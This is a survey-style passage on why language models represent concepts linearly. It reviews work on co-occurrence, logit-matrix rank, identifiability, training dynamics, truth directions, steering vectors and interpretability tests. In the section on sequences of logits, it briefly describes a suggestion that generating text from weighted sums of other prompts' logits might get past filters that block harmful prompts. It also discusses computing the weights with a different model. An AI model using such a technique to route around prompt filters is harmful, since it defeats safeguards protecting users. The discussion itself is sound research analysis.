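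In the association table for the months of the year, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves, and word-embedding models learn the strongest ones. The first sine and cosine place the months on a circle, and higher-frequency waves add ripples to the circle. If the association falls by a factor of e for every six months of separation, the second pair of waves is about half as large as the first, according to a formula that Karkada and colleagues derive.

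Years don't wrap around, so their vectors form an open, rippled curve. A linear probe can still read out the year, because a weighted sum of several waves can approximate a straight line. Each additional wave makes the reading more precise. Karkada and colleagues derived these curves for word embeddings and found closely matching curves in the internal vectors of large language models.

This is better evidence for the role of text than the analogies alone, because the same statistics also predict where simple linear structure should be absent. The circle of months persisted in vectors of moderate dimension even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that named two months. Many other words vary with the time of year, just as many vary with gender. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also attributes the geometry of concept hierarchies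 to co-occurrence.

### From neighbouring words to whole contexts

A next-token predictor conditions on an ordered context, not on a single neighbour. To connect the two, suppose that the words of a context are independent of one another once we know the next word. Bayes' rule then gives

log [p("queen" | s) / p("king" | s)] = log [p("queen") / p("king")] + Σ_c log [p(c | "queen") / p(c | "king")],

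where the sum runs over the words c in the context. If the co-occurrence ratios match those of "woman" and "man", the two sums are equal in every context, and the log-odds of the two pairs differ only by a constant.

Unembedding differences are strictly parallel only if the corresponding log-odds are proportional. In the example, suppose that "woman" is as common as "man" but "queen" is half as common as "king". If the context contains only "she", the odds are 8 for "woman" over "man" and 4 for "queen" over "king". If it contains only "beard", they are 1/8 and 1/16. The base-2 log-odds are therefore 3 and 2 with "she", and −3 and −4 with "beard". They differ by 1 in both contexts but are not proportional.

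A model with an output bias can put this constant in the bias and keep the rest of the two differences parallel. Relational linearity allows a constant anyway. The assumption that context words act independently is a bigger problem, since it ignores word order and fixed phrases like "among the lucky few". Co-occurrence therefore explains why the differences in language models are roughly but not exactly parallel.

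### Histories and continuations

Relational linearity also concerns what the model would predict after a further string of text. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* measures this with the *extended logit matrix*, a table with a row for each history and a column for each pair of a continuation and a next token. The main experiments use OLMo-7b and OLMo-1b, and others cover a range of open models.

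The team took up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations from datasets such as Wikipedia. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the full table would have ten trillion entries, so they kept only the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation.

In OLMo-7b, the singular values shrink gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^−0.536, so the measurements do not give a single number for the rank. The squares of the singular values have a finite sum only if the magnitude of the exponent exceeds one half. In that case, some fixed rank is enough for any given accuracy, however large the table grows. If the magnitude is below one half, the required rank grows in proportion to the table.

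An exponent of 0.536 is only just above the threshold. If the singular values followed this law indefinitely, the best rank-500 approximation would still miss about 61% of the table's total squared size, and reducing this to 10% would take a rank in the tens of trillions. "Low rank" therefore describes the trend in the singular values and doesn't imply that a few hundred numbers capture all of a model's predictions about a text. In an untrained OLMo-1b the exponent was about 0.374, so the structure comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

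Approximations can still predict ordinary continuations well. In the experiment that approximated the logits after 50 Wikipedia passages by weighted sums, the team also generated text to follow each of these target prompts. For each new token, they ran OLMo-1b on each of the other prompts plus the text generated so far, summed the logits with the same weights, and sampled from the result. The model never received the target prompt during generation.

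They generated five 15-token continuations for each target. The other prompts were ordinary passages in one version and scrambled tokens in the second. The table gives the KL divergence from the model's real predictions, summed over the 15 tokens.

| Source of the predictions | Ordinary prompts | Scrambled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted to longer continuations | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| Weights fitted to the next token only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
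| The model with only five tokens of context | 17.77 | 17.56 |
| An earlier checkpoint of the model | 6.46 | 6.55 |

The best result was a divergence of about 0.19 per token. Even with scrambled prompts, the continuations reflected the content of the target. The paper suggests that such a method might get past filters that block harmful prompts. However, the team found the weights by running the model on the target prompt followed by other continuations, so a filter would still have received that prompt. They propose calculating the weights with a different model but did not try it. This might work, since linear relationships between histories partly carried over from one model to another.

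If the table had exact rank r, each history s would have an r-dimensional vector φ(s), and each column a vector ψ(q, y), such that the logit of token y after s⌢q is φ(s)·ψ(q, y). The log-odds of "yes" over "no" after any query would then be a linear function of φ(s). So low rank guarantees that the logits of all continuations are linear in *some* vector representing the history.

Relational linearity is a stronger condition, because it requires the log-odds of the reply to be an affine function of the next-token log-odds before the query. Suppose that φ(s) = (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the language of a text and x₂ is the narrator's gender, and that only x₁ affects the next token before a query. After "Is the narrator a woman?", the log-odds of "yes" depend on x₂. The table has rank 2 and the log-odds after every query are linear in φ(s), but the log-odds of "yes" are not an affine function of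 the next-token log-odds before the query, which don't depend on x₂.

In the second row of the results, which uses ordinary prompts, the divergence is almost four times that in the first row. Real models thus seem to show the weaker regularity more strongly than the one the all-or-none theorem requires.

### Concepts as hidden causes of text

Another approach starts from the concepts themselves. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, treat them as hidden variables that generate the text, and argue that a model trained to predict the next token must represent them linearly. Let c be a complete combination of concept values, such as English, formal and about sport. Their theorem states that

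f(s) ≈ A [log p(c | s)]_c + b,

where the vector in brackets lists the log-probability of every combination given the context, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. If this held, changing one concept would move the embedding in a consistent direction, and a linear probe could read the concept out.

The argument uses Bayes' rule. If the context tells us nothing more about the next token once we know the concepts, then for every c that is possible in the context

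log p(y | s) = log p(c | s) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | s, y).

Liu and colleagues average this equation over c, with weights p(c | y), and subtract the same equation for the pivot token. The first term on the right becomes a linear function of the log-probabilities, and the second a constant for each token. The third is a remainder that has to vanish. In full, the theorem assumes that:

- The concepts are discrete, and the context and the next token are independent given the concepts.
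- The model has learned the true distribution exactly.
- The unembeddings satisfy the diversity condition.
- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts, so the most likely combination has probability 1 − ε with ε close to zero.
- The distribution p(c | y) barely differs between the tokens used in the proof. The difference must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|.
- Switching between these tokens barely changes log p(c | s, y) for any combination c.

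The last three assumptions are meant to remove the remainder, but a small example shows that they are not sufficient. The example has one yes-or-no concept and two equally common tokens. The concept is "yes" 60% of the time when the first token occurs and 40% of the time when the second does. The theorem's linear formula then gives the log-odds of the first token over the second as 0.2 times the log-odds of the concept.

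| Probability of the concept given the context | Linear formula | True log-odds of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| 99.9999% | 2.76 | 0.41 |

Even complete certainty about the concept makes the first token only 1.5 times as likely as the second, so the true log-odds level off and are not a linear function of the concept's log-odds.

These tokens differ too much to satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, so suppose the percentages are 50.1% and 49.9% instead. At a probability of 99.9%, the formula gives 0.0138, while the true value is 0.0040. The error is tiny, consistent with the theorem, but the true value is tiny too, and the formula's result is still about 3.5 times as large. Recovering the embedding requires dividing by the difference between the unembeddings. If that difference is equally tiny, the error in the embedding is large again.

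Liu and colleagues state an exact result for the case ε = 0, and their proof has a related gap. It uses that log p(c | s, y) is zero for the one correct combination, but the average also includes other combinations that can occur with the token y, and for those the logarithm is minus infinity.

The linear relationship does hold exactly in the opposite situation, when each of two tokens occurs with only one value of the concept. Suppose "Rome" occurs only in English and "Roma" only in Italian, and the next token depends only on the language. Then p("Rome" | s) = p("Rome" | English) p(English | s), and likewise for "Roma", so

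log [p("Rome" | s) / p("Roma" | s)] = log [p(English | s) / p(Italian | s)] + constant.

If "Rome" makes up one in 1,000 English words and "Roma" three in 1,000 Italian words, a text that is English with 90% probability and otherwise Italian has odds of 9 for English over Italian and 3 for "Rome" over "Roma" as the next word. At 99%, the odds are 99 and 33. If the answer to "Is the text written in English?" reflects the model's uncertainty, the odds of "yes" over "no" are always three times those of "Rome" over "Roma". This is relational linearity, and it follows directly from the statistics of the text.

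Valer and colleagues found that truthfulness was closer to linear than language in the final layers of Llama and Gemma. One would expect the reverse, because hardly any word occurs only after true statements. Models' outputs may not faithfully reflect their uncertainty, or several weakly informative tokens may together have the same effect as one exclusive pair.

The conference abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* calls the linear map invertible, while the longer text says only "linear". The weaker wording is correct because each row of A combines differences between two probability distributions. The entries of each difference sum to zero, so A maps any vector of equal numbers to zero and is not invertible. The number of concept combinations is also a problem, because thirteen yes-or-no concepts have 8,192 combinations, twice the width of LLaMA 7B. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) builds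 on the theorem but uses a separate list of log-probabilities for each concept, which reduces these 8,192 entries to 26.

Liu and colleagues tried to check their assumptions on trained models by fitting linear probes for the 27 concepts of Park and colleagues and rescaling the probes' outputs to sum to one, to approximate p(c | s). The theorem requires ε near zero, but their estimate was 0.747 even at the lowest 5% of inputs. They still conclude that the remainder is negligible, because the product of |log ε| and the difference between tokens was at most 0.086. That product is small mainly because ε is close to 1. With the same differences and ε = 0.01, it would reach 1.35. The rescaling also treats the concepts as mutually exclusive, although a word can be both French and plural.

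Their main experiment compares two vectors for each of the 27 concepts: the average difference between the embeddings of paired words, and the weights of a linear classifier that separates them. In LLaMA-2, Llama-3, Pythia and DeepSeek-R1 models, each classifier's weights aligned much better with the average difference for its own concept than with those for other concepts. This held when they computed the two vectors from separate halves of the word pairs, but not when they shuffled the labels. Eight new sets of pairs, including good/bad and authentic/fake, gave similar results.

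The result confirms that the concepts have consistent directions, but any two groups of vectors separated by a consistent shift would produce it. It therefore does not test whether position along a direction tracks the logarithm of a probability. In simulations with known binary concepts, a linear classifier recovered the concepts more accurately when the network received more of the variables that the concepts generated. This does not test the logarithmic form either, because more evidence about a concept makes it easier to classify under almost any theory.

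## Emergence of linear representations in training

An *emergence* explanation describes how training produces linear structure, or why it selects linear solutions over others that fit the text equally well. Identifiability results compare finished models regardless of how they were produced, so the all-or-none theorem would also apply to a language model whose weights were written by hand.

Training can matter because it determines which of the many distributions with almost the same loss a model learns. It also determines which of the many models with that same distribution training produces. Marconato and colleagues leave it to future work to prove why linear properties emerge, "if they do at all".

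### Constant odds and open concepts

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) gives the most developed explanation of this kind. In its simplified model of text, each token stands for a different combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or female. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes "royal" but not the gender, so the next token could be "king" or "queen". The probabilities of the open concepts depend only on the fixed ones.

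Their first theorem is about contexts that leave a concept open. Suppose that, in every context that leaves gender open, the model gives the female version of any word odds of 2 to 1 over the male version. Then g("queen") − g("king") has an inner product of log 2 with the embedding of each of these contexts, and so does the difference for every other female-male pair. The differences therefore have the same projection onto the span of these embeddings, which makes them parallel there. The condition holds if the concepts are independent.

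This argument uses only the model's probabilities, so it applies to any model with the same distribution. Like explanations based on word co-occurrence, it is statistical and does not involve training. Its scope is also limited. If both genders are equally common, the log-odds and all the projections are zero. The theorem does not cover the part of "queen" minus "king" that responds to a context like "She became the", because such a context fixes the gender.

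### The direction that gradient descent picks

In this picture, "king" has probability zero when the context fixes the gender as female, so training keeps widening the gap between the two scores. The vectors can move in many directions that widen this gap without limit, and the training method determines which one they take. The usual method is *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

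For a small example, let the context that fixes only "female" have the embedding (1, 1), and let the one that fixes only "male" have (−1, 1). If a female-minus-male difference between unembeddings is (a, b), its log-odds are a + b in the first context and b − a in the second. Jiang and colleagues replace the full training loss with a simpler one, which here is

e^−(a+b) + e^−(a−b).

This approaches zero as k grows, whether the difference is (k, k/2) or (k, −k/2). One word pair could have the first difference and another the second. The model would predict both perfectly in the limit, but their differences would stay 53 degrees apart.

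Gradient descent, however, increases a and shrinks b. Suppose that (a, b) starts at (0, 1) for "queen" minus "king" and at (0, −1) for "reine" minus "roi", so the two differences point in opposite directions. With small steps, by the time a reaches 3, b has shrunk to 0.06 for the first and −0.06 for the second, and the angle between the two differences is about 2 degrees.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with fixed embeddings, this happens to all pairs of tokens that differ only in the chosen concept. They require the two embeddings to differ, but neither can be a positive multiple of the other, because then no direction could separate the two contexts. If training also adjusts the embeddings, and all the vectors start perpendicular to one another and equal in length, the difference between the two embeddings also turns to the same direction.

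Identifiability can't explain why the embedding difference aligns with the unembedding difference. Equivalent models have the same inner product between the two, but if it is positive, the angle between them can be anything below 90 degrees, depending on the model.

The alignment also affects angles between concepts. If fixing one concept doesn't change the log-odds of another, the embedding difference for the first is perpendicular to the unembedding difference for the second. This holds in every equivalent model. Once gradient descent has aligned the two kinds of vectors, the unembedding differences for the two concepts are perpendicular too. The training method may therefore favour certain angles even though the training objective doesn't, as Park and colleagues warned.

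The theory analyses one part of the training problem in isolation because the whole is too complex. It also covers only the final layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, so it can't explain the truth directions in middle layers.

### Simulations and LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on data from random statistical models with three to seven concepts. The unembedding differences for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to nearly 1 with one another, and their similarity to the embedding differences was almost as high. The differences aligned even though the concepts generally depended on one another, which violates the condition of the first theorem. This supports a role for gradient descent.

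The simulation trained only a table of vectors, not a transformer. Its contexts also determined some concepts with certainty, the condition under which gradient descent has this effect. Results were weaker when many combinations of concepts never occurred, as in real vocabularies. With 12 concepts, the average cosine similarity was still 0.90 for unembedding differences but only 0.55 for embedding differences.

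In LLaMA-2-7B, the average difference between the embeddings of French and Spanish versions of the same sentences was most similar, among the 27 concept directions of Park and colleagues, to the directions for related language pairs. In a second test, which used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "too wide" and "too narrow", the average cosine between embedding and unembedding differences was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for others.

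Jiang and colleagues regard this partial alignment as strong support, but any model that predicts well would show some of it, however it was trained. Such a model gives French words higher odds over Spanish ones after a French sentence than after a Spanish one. This change in log-odds equals the inner product of the difference between the context embeddings and the difference between the word unembeddings, so the inner product and the cosine must be positive. Only the size of the cosine could be evidence for the theory, and the measured cosines are far below those in the simulations.

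### How often a fact appears

The theory treats all concepts alike, but the relations Hernandez and colleagues studied ranged from almost perfectly linear to not linear at all. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked whether the training text explains this variation. They fitted the same kind of affine map as Hernandez and colleagues, using 25 factual relations from the same dataset.

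They scored each map by how often edits based on it changed the model's answer to the object of a different subject. They counted how often the relation's subjects and objects occurred together in a training sequence. For two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they did this at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For GPT-J, they had only the finished model and counts from its whole corpus.

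The score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times subjects and objects co-occurred, compared with 0.66 for subject mentions and 0.59 for object mentions. On average, more than 90% of the edits worked once the subjects and objects of a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Relations that passed the threshold early in training had good linear maps by then.

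The link between frequency and linearity was consistent enough that Merullo and colleagues could estimate how often an object occurs in the training text from how linear its relation is. They trained a regression on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, where 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. For a regression that used the model's accuracy and its probabilities for the right answers, the figure was 42%.

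These results are correlational. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require retraining models on altered text, which was too expensive. Common relations may also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as the number of possible answers. Following one relation through training avoids that problem, but the model's recall of the facts also improves as the count rises.

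The effect of frequency is easier to explain by learning than by the true distribution of text. A model that had learned the distribution perfectly would predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is" equally well whether the training text contained this fact 50 times or 5,000 times. The distribution might also contribute, since a frequent fact affects predictions elsewhere, such as how likely "Paris" is in any passage about France.

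### When a truth direction appears

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, followed a single linear feature through training. They hypothesized that false statements tend to occur near other false statements. In 2,913 news articles, about 2.1% of the event mentions with a definite label were false, but two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one false statement can therefore better predict the next statement.

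One study trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute. Both attributes were correct in 99% of the sequences and random in the rest. The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that point, it still predicted the correct second attribute even if the first one was wrong. A linear probe could distinguish true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches.

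Linear structure appeared at about the same time as the network's predictions after false statements changed, which is when the distribution itself began to depend on truth. The delay therefore doesn't favour emergence over identifiability. However, the distribution doesn't explain why the network encoded truth linearly.

In this network, the normalisation step made true and false statements linearly separable. The attribute that the network recalls and the one in the text partly cancel if they match, and leave a remainder if they don't. Suppose a true statement gives the vector (1, 0), while false ones give (1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on the facts. No line can separate them, because the true vector is the midpoint of the false ones. Dividing each vector by its length leaves the true one at (1, 0) but moves the false ones to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). A probe that reads the first coordinate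 can now separate them.

Small transformers trained on ordinary sentences about facts similarly showed memorisation followed by linear encoding. Ravfogel and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B at different points in its training. They gave it statements after true or false context, measured how often it completed them correctly, and used a linear probe to predict whether the context was true, where a score of 0.5 is chance.

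| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see a faint resemblance to the two phases here, but the evidence is weak because recall and the probe score rose almost together. Each had made about three quarters of its total gain by step 20,000. They suggest that a real model is exposed to new facts throughout training, which would blur the phases. They also found no sign that normalisation creates the truth direction in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers.

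### Circles and relations without a linear map

Some concepts with several values don't lie along one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such cases with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors into sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions and found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Experiments that edited the models' vectors indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to calculate with days and months.

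Representing the days of the week as points on a circle is compatible with several forms of linearity. The circle lies in a plane, and a rotation matrix maps each day to the next. A linear probe can also detect Monday, since a line can separate any one of the seven points from the other six.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between days on the circle of weekday vectors mean anything. In an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they moved a weekday's vector around this circle and measured the effect on later layers. The effect was small near each day and large in between, so the network behaved as if it had seven separate states.

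The time of day didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the vector along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but a shift in another direction changed it by one to two hours.

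The identifiability theorem doesn't predict these circles, because they occur in layers it doesn't cover. The theory of Jiang and colleagues doesn't predict them either, because it deals with yes-or-no concepts. At most, it suggests a direction for each question such as "Is it Monday?", which would fit seven separate states but wouldn't put them in order. The co-occurrence statistics that Karkada and colleagues studied do predict the order.

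Gradient descent doesn't give every fact a linear representation, even once a model has learned it. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but only 44% of the edits with the linear map worked. The stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, so the failure fits the frequency thresholds. For foods and their countries of origin, by contrast, 65% of the edits worked at one point in training, although the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly.

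Lee and colleagues report no linear map between companies and their chief executives in either GPT-J or OLMo-7B. Two models with the same next-token distribution would share failures like this one. But the frequency explanation also predicts shared failures, because rare facts are likely to be rare in both training corpora.

### Changing the training method but not the data

To separate the explanations, one could train networks on the same text with different optimisers or architectures until their log-odds, not just their losses, nearly match. Linear properties of the final layer that lie within the effective subspaces should then be nearly the same in all the networks, except for properties that depend on directions with little effect on the output. If truth directions in the middle layers appeared under some training methods but not others, the distribution could not explain them.

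The opposite experiment would keep the training method and change the text. For example, one could rearrange a corpus so that false statements no longer cluster and check whether a truth direction still forms.

Jiang and colleagues repeated their small simulation with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of stochastic gradient descent. With seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between unembedding differences fell only from 0.995 to 0.966, and the cosine similarity between embedding and unembedding differences fell from 0.981 to 0.929. Linear structure in this setting therefore doesn't depend on one optimiser, although both optimisers follow the gradient.

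Changing the size of a network can have a much larger effect. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine symbols, chosen from 30. These networks read tokens one at a time and keep everything in a single vector. The researchers varied only the width of this vector and kept the data and optimiser the same.

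The narrowest networks stored each symbol at a different scale, much as the number 3.52 stores the digits 3, 5 and 2. To read the digits back, you take the whole-number part, subtract it, multiply the rest by ten and repeat. No linear function of 3.52 picks out the second digit. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion* representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

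They tested three hypotheses by editing the stored vector and checking whether the network then produced the intended sequence:

| Width | Sequences repeated correctly | Edits that worked: one subspace per symbol | Edits that worked: one subspace per pair of neighbours | Edits that worked: onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
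| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion edits also work in wide networks, probably because they can approximate the way those networks store symbols. But separate linear subspaces for single symbols appear only when the vector has enough dimensions. Nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 combinations, too many to separate fully in a vector of 64 numbers.

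The identifiability theorem allows this variation. An output layer for about 30 tokens uses at most about 30 dimensions, so even the narrowest network has dimensions that don't affect the next prediction, and the theorem doesn't restrict what the network stores in them. Networks with equal accuracy can also assign different probabilities. But the result shows that good performance on the same data is not enough to produce a linear code.

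Besides width, the code a network learns depends on whether it receives each symbol it produces as its next input. Peeling off layers works only with this feedback. When Csordás and colleagues removed it, small networks of the same width learned linear codes.

Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar effect of architecture on truth directions. They trained two versions of their one-layer transformer on true statements only. One always gave equal weight to all earlier tokens, and it formed a linear boundary between true and false statements. The other could learn which tokens to attend to, but it soon stopped attending to the first statement, and no truth direction appeared. Because training included no false statements, the loss didn't constrain what either network did with them, so whether a truth direction formed depended on the architecture.

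## Properties of a network and properties of its training distribution

The same training data can produce a linear code in one network but not in another, so a truth direction could reflect a property of the text or only how one network stores it. A test based on the all-or-none theorem could distinguish the two cases.

### The test

A finding about a trained model describes the model's distribution if it must also hold for every other network that assigns the same next-token probabilities as the original in every context. Otherwise, it describes the particular network.

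The model's distribution is not the distribution of text, so there are three objects to keep apart:

- The *text distribution* is how often each token follows each context in what people write.
- The *learned distribution* is the set of probabilities that one trained model assigns, including after strings that nobody has ever written.
- The *network* is the weights and the vectors that they produce.

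A finding can pass the test and still not be true of text. If a model mistakes Dutch for English, every equivalent model makes the same mistake, so the mistake is a property of the learned distribution. The same is true of the small transformer's completions of "abaa", a prompt that never occurs in its training data. To draw a conclusion about text, a researcher also has to show that the model predicts well in the relevant contexts.

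A finding that fails the test can still be common. For example, the middle layers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma have matching truth directions. The result also depends on which networks are allowed as replacements. Angles between final-layer vectors fail the test if any next-token predictor can replace the network, but they can pass if the replacement must also use RMSNorm.

### Five kinds of finding

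| Finding | Must every equivalent model share it? |
|---|---|
| Final-layer probe with weights in 𝓜 | Yes, with the same score for every text |
| Middle-layer probe | No |
| Steering vector in a middle layer | No |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | No, not even at the final layer |
| Circuit | No |

Anyone can compute the score of a final-layer probe from the model's output probabilities, so the score passes the test. The coordinates of the probe's weight vector do not pass, because they still depend on the network.

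Later layers can undo an invertible non-linear change to a middle layer, so a probe's accuracy at that layer is a property of the network rather than of its training distribution.

**Steering vectors.** The same kind of change can remove a steering vector. In the earlier example, the first coordinate of a layer was −2, 0 or 2 depending on the topic, and the second was 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Adding (2, 0) moves a statement to the next topic without changing its truth value. Suppose we add the square of the first coordinate to the second, and the later layers subtract it. The predictions stay the same, but true statements about the three topics are now at (−2, 5), (0, 1) and (2, 5). Moving from the first topic to the second takes (2, −4) and moving from the second to the third takes (2, 4), so no single vector does both.

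At the final layer, by contrast, every steering vector has a counterpart in each equivalent model.

**Sparse-autoencoder features.** Yao and colleagues point out that if an invertible matrix A multiplies all the vectors, one can multiply the autoencoder's dictionary by A and adjust its encoder so that the same features are active on every text. But A also multiplies the autoencoder's error in approximating each vector, and training minimises the length of that error. Suppose one dictionary leaves an error of (1, 0) and another leaves (0, 2), so training favours the first. In an equivalent model whose first coordinate is ten times as large, the errors are (10, 0) and (0, 2), so training favours the second. An autoencoder trained afresh on the equivalent model might therefore learn different features, even though the original dictionary can carry over exactly.

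A *circuit* is a subset of a network's neurons and connections that reproduces some behaviour on its own. An equivalent model might have a different number of layers, and would then contain no corresponding neurons.

### A study of interchangeable steering vectors

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make the related claim that a single network's outputs cannot determine a steering vector, because infinitely many other vectors have the same effect.

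The argument uses the Jacobian J of the output scores with respect to a middle-layer vector. For small α, adding αv changes the scores by about αJv. If Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ steer the model identically. The vectors with Jv₀ = 0 form the *null space* of J. They are the middle-layer counterpart of final-layer directions perpendicular to every unembedding difference.

The algebra is correct, but it requires a nonzero vector in the null space of J. J has one row per token and one column per dimension, and since there are far more tokens than dimensions, there may be no such vector. J also changes with the prompt, so v₀ would have to lie in the null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on the low *effective* rank of J, which means that many directions have little effect, not that they have none.

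They estimate the size of the null space from the vectors of 200 prompts, which vary appreciably in only 57 to 63 directions in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. If each prompt contributes one vector, 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look unused in any network. A direction in which the vectors happen not to vary could also still change the output when one adds something to it, and they acknowledge that they have not verified the link. (Their figure of about 94% for Llama's null space fits a width of 1,000. With the real width, it would be almost 99%.)

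The experiments used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a steering vector v by averaging the difference between middle-layer vectors over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then steered the model on 100 other prompts, once with v and once with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1, and scored the outputs with classifiers. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible.

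| Compared with steering by v | Size of Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| v plus a random vector, average of ten, by trait and model | 0.06–0.19 |
| v plus a random vector, average of fifty, by trait and model | 0.08–0.29 |
| A vector found by principal component analysis | 0.005–0.25 |
| v plus a random vector, truthfulness and agreeableness, in a separate test of different prompt types | Up to about 0.7 |

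Most of these effects are tiny. Two independent samples of 100 scores with no real difference would give a Cohen's d of about 0.11 on average, and the ten random vectors averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. The exception is the value near 0.7, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits. But noisier scores have a larger standard deviation, which makes Cohen's d smaller for the same difference in mean scores.

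However, the added vectors may have been too short to matter. They have length 1, while v is not rescaled after averaging. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns v by less than 6 degrees, so we would expect little change with or without a null space.

Another of their experiments matched the lengths and measured the output scores directly. Adding the perpendicular vector moved the scores 54–105% as much as steering with v had. The figure would be zero for a vector in the null space.

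Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise instead that replacing v with a random vector of equal length moved the scores further than adding a perpendicular one did. The shift from adding was between 0.47 and 0.73 times the shift from replacing. But replacing v removes its effect as well as adding a new one. If every vector shifted the scores equally far in unrelated directions, this ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. In Qwen it was always between 0.67 and 0.73.

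Equal effects could also mean that the steering was weak. If v barely changes a trait, any other vector that barely changes it will get the same score. The comparison with principal component analysis supports this explanation. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were more than 120 degrees apart, yet Cohen's d was only 0.19. Principal component analysis finds a line but doesn't determine which direction along it is positive, and in the linear approximation, reversing a vector reverses its effect. The vector it produces could therefore match v in either direction only if both had little effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that steering reliably shifted behaviour in the intended direction, but the comparisons are hard to interpret without the corresponding effect sizes for steered against unsteered text.

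The experiments are good evidence that steering tolerates small changes to the vector. They don't show that a large part of the space has no effect on the output.

### Rewriting the weights

Venkatesh and Kurapath add an exact result that doesn't require a null space. Multiplying a layer's vectors by an invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights by A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, and Av steers the new network just as v steered the old one. Only some choices of A work in real transformers, because of their normalisation steps and skip connections.

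Yao and colleagues use the rewritings that an architecture allows as a test. If such a rewriting changes a quantity, that quantity is not a property of the network's function.

Their main example is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a *query* vector for the current token and a *key* vector for each token it can draw on. The inner product of the query and a key determines how much information the head takes from that key's token. Suppose the query is (2, 3) and two keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the inner products are 2 and 3. One can rewrite the weights so that the query becomes (2, 1) and the keys become (1, 0) and (1, 1). The inner products are still 2 and 3, but the angle between the keys has fallen from 90 to 45 degrees.

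This affects some published analyses. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works, but rewriting the original model without changing its function could change which tokens KeyDiff discards, so the cosines can't explain that function. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text. This allows fewer rewritings, but the conclusion still holds.

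The test's result depends on where in the network one measures. Rewriting queries and keys doesn't change the *residual stream*, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, so it doesn't rule out claims about angles there.

A quantity that fails this test also fails the test based on equivalent models, since the rewritten network is an equivalent model. The reverse is not true, because a transformer may be unable to implement the squaring trick that destroyed the steering vector, while some other equivalent model can.

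One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, so their geometry is a fact about the model people actually use. Yao and colleagues agree, and ask only that researchers show the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything more general.

### Findings that appear without training

A check that takes less compute is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. Such a network makes useless predictions and is not equivalent to the trained one, so this check tests only whether the finding depends on training.

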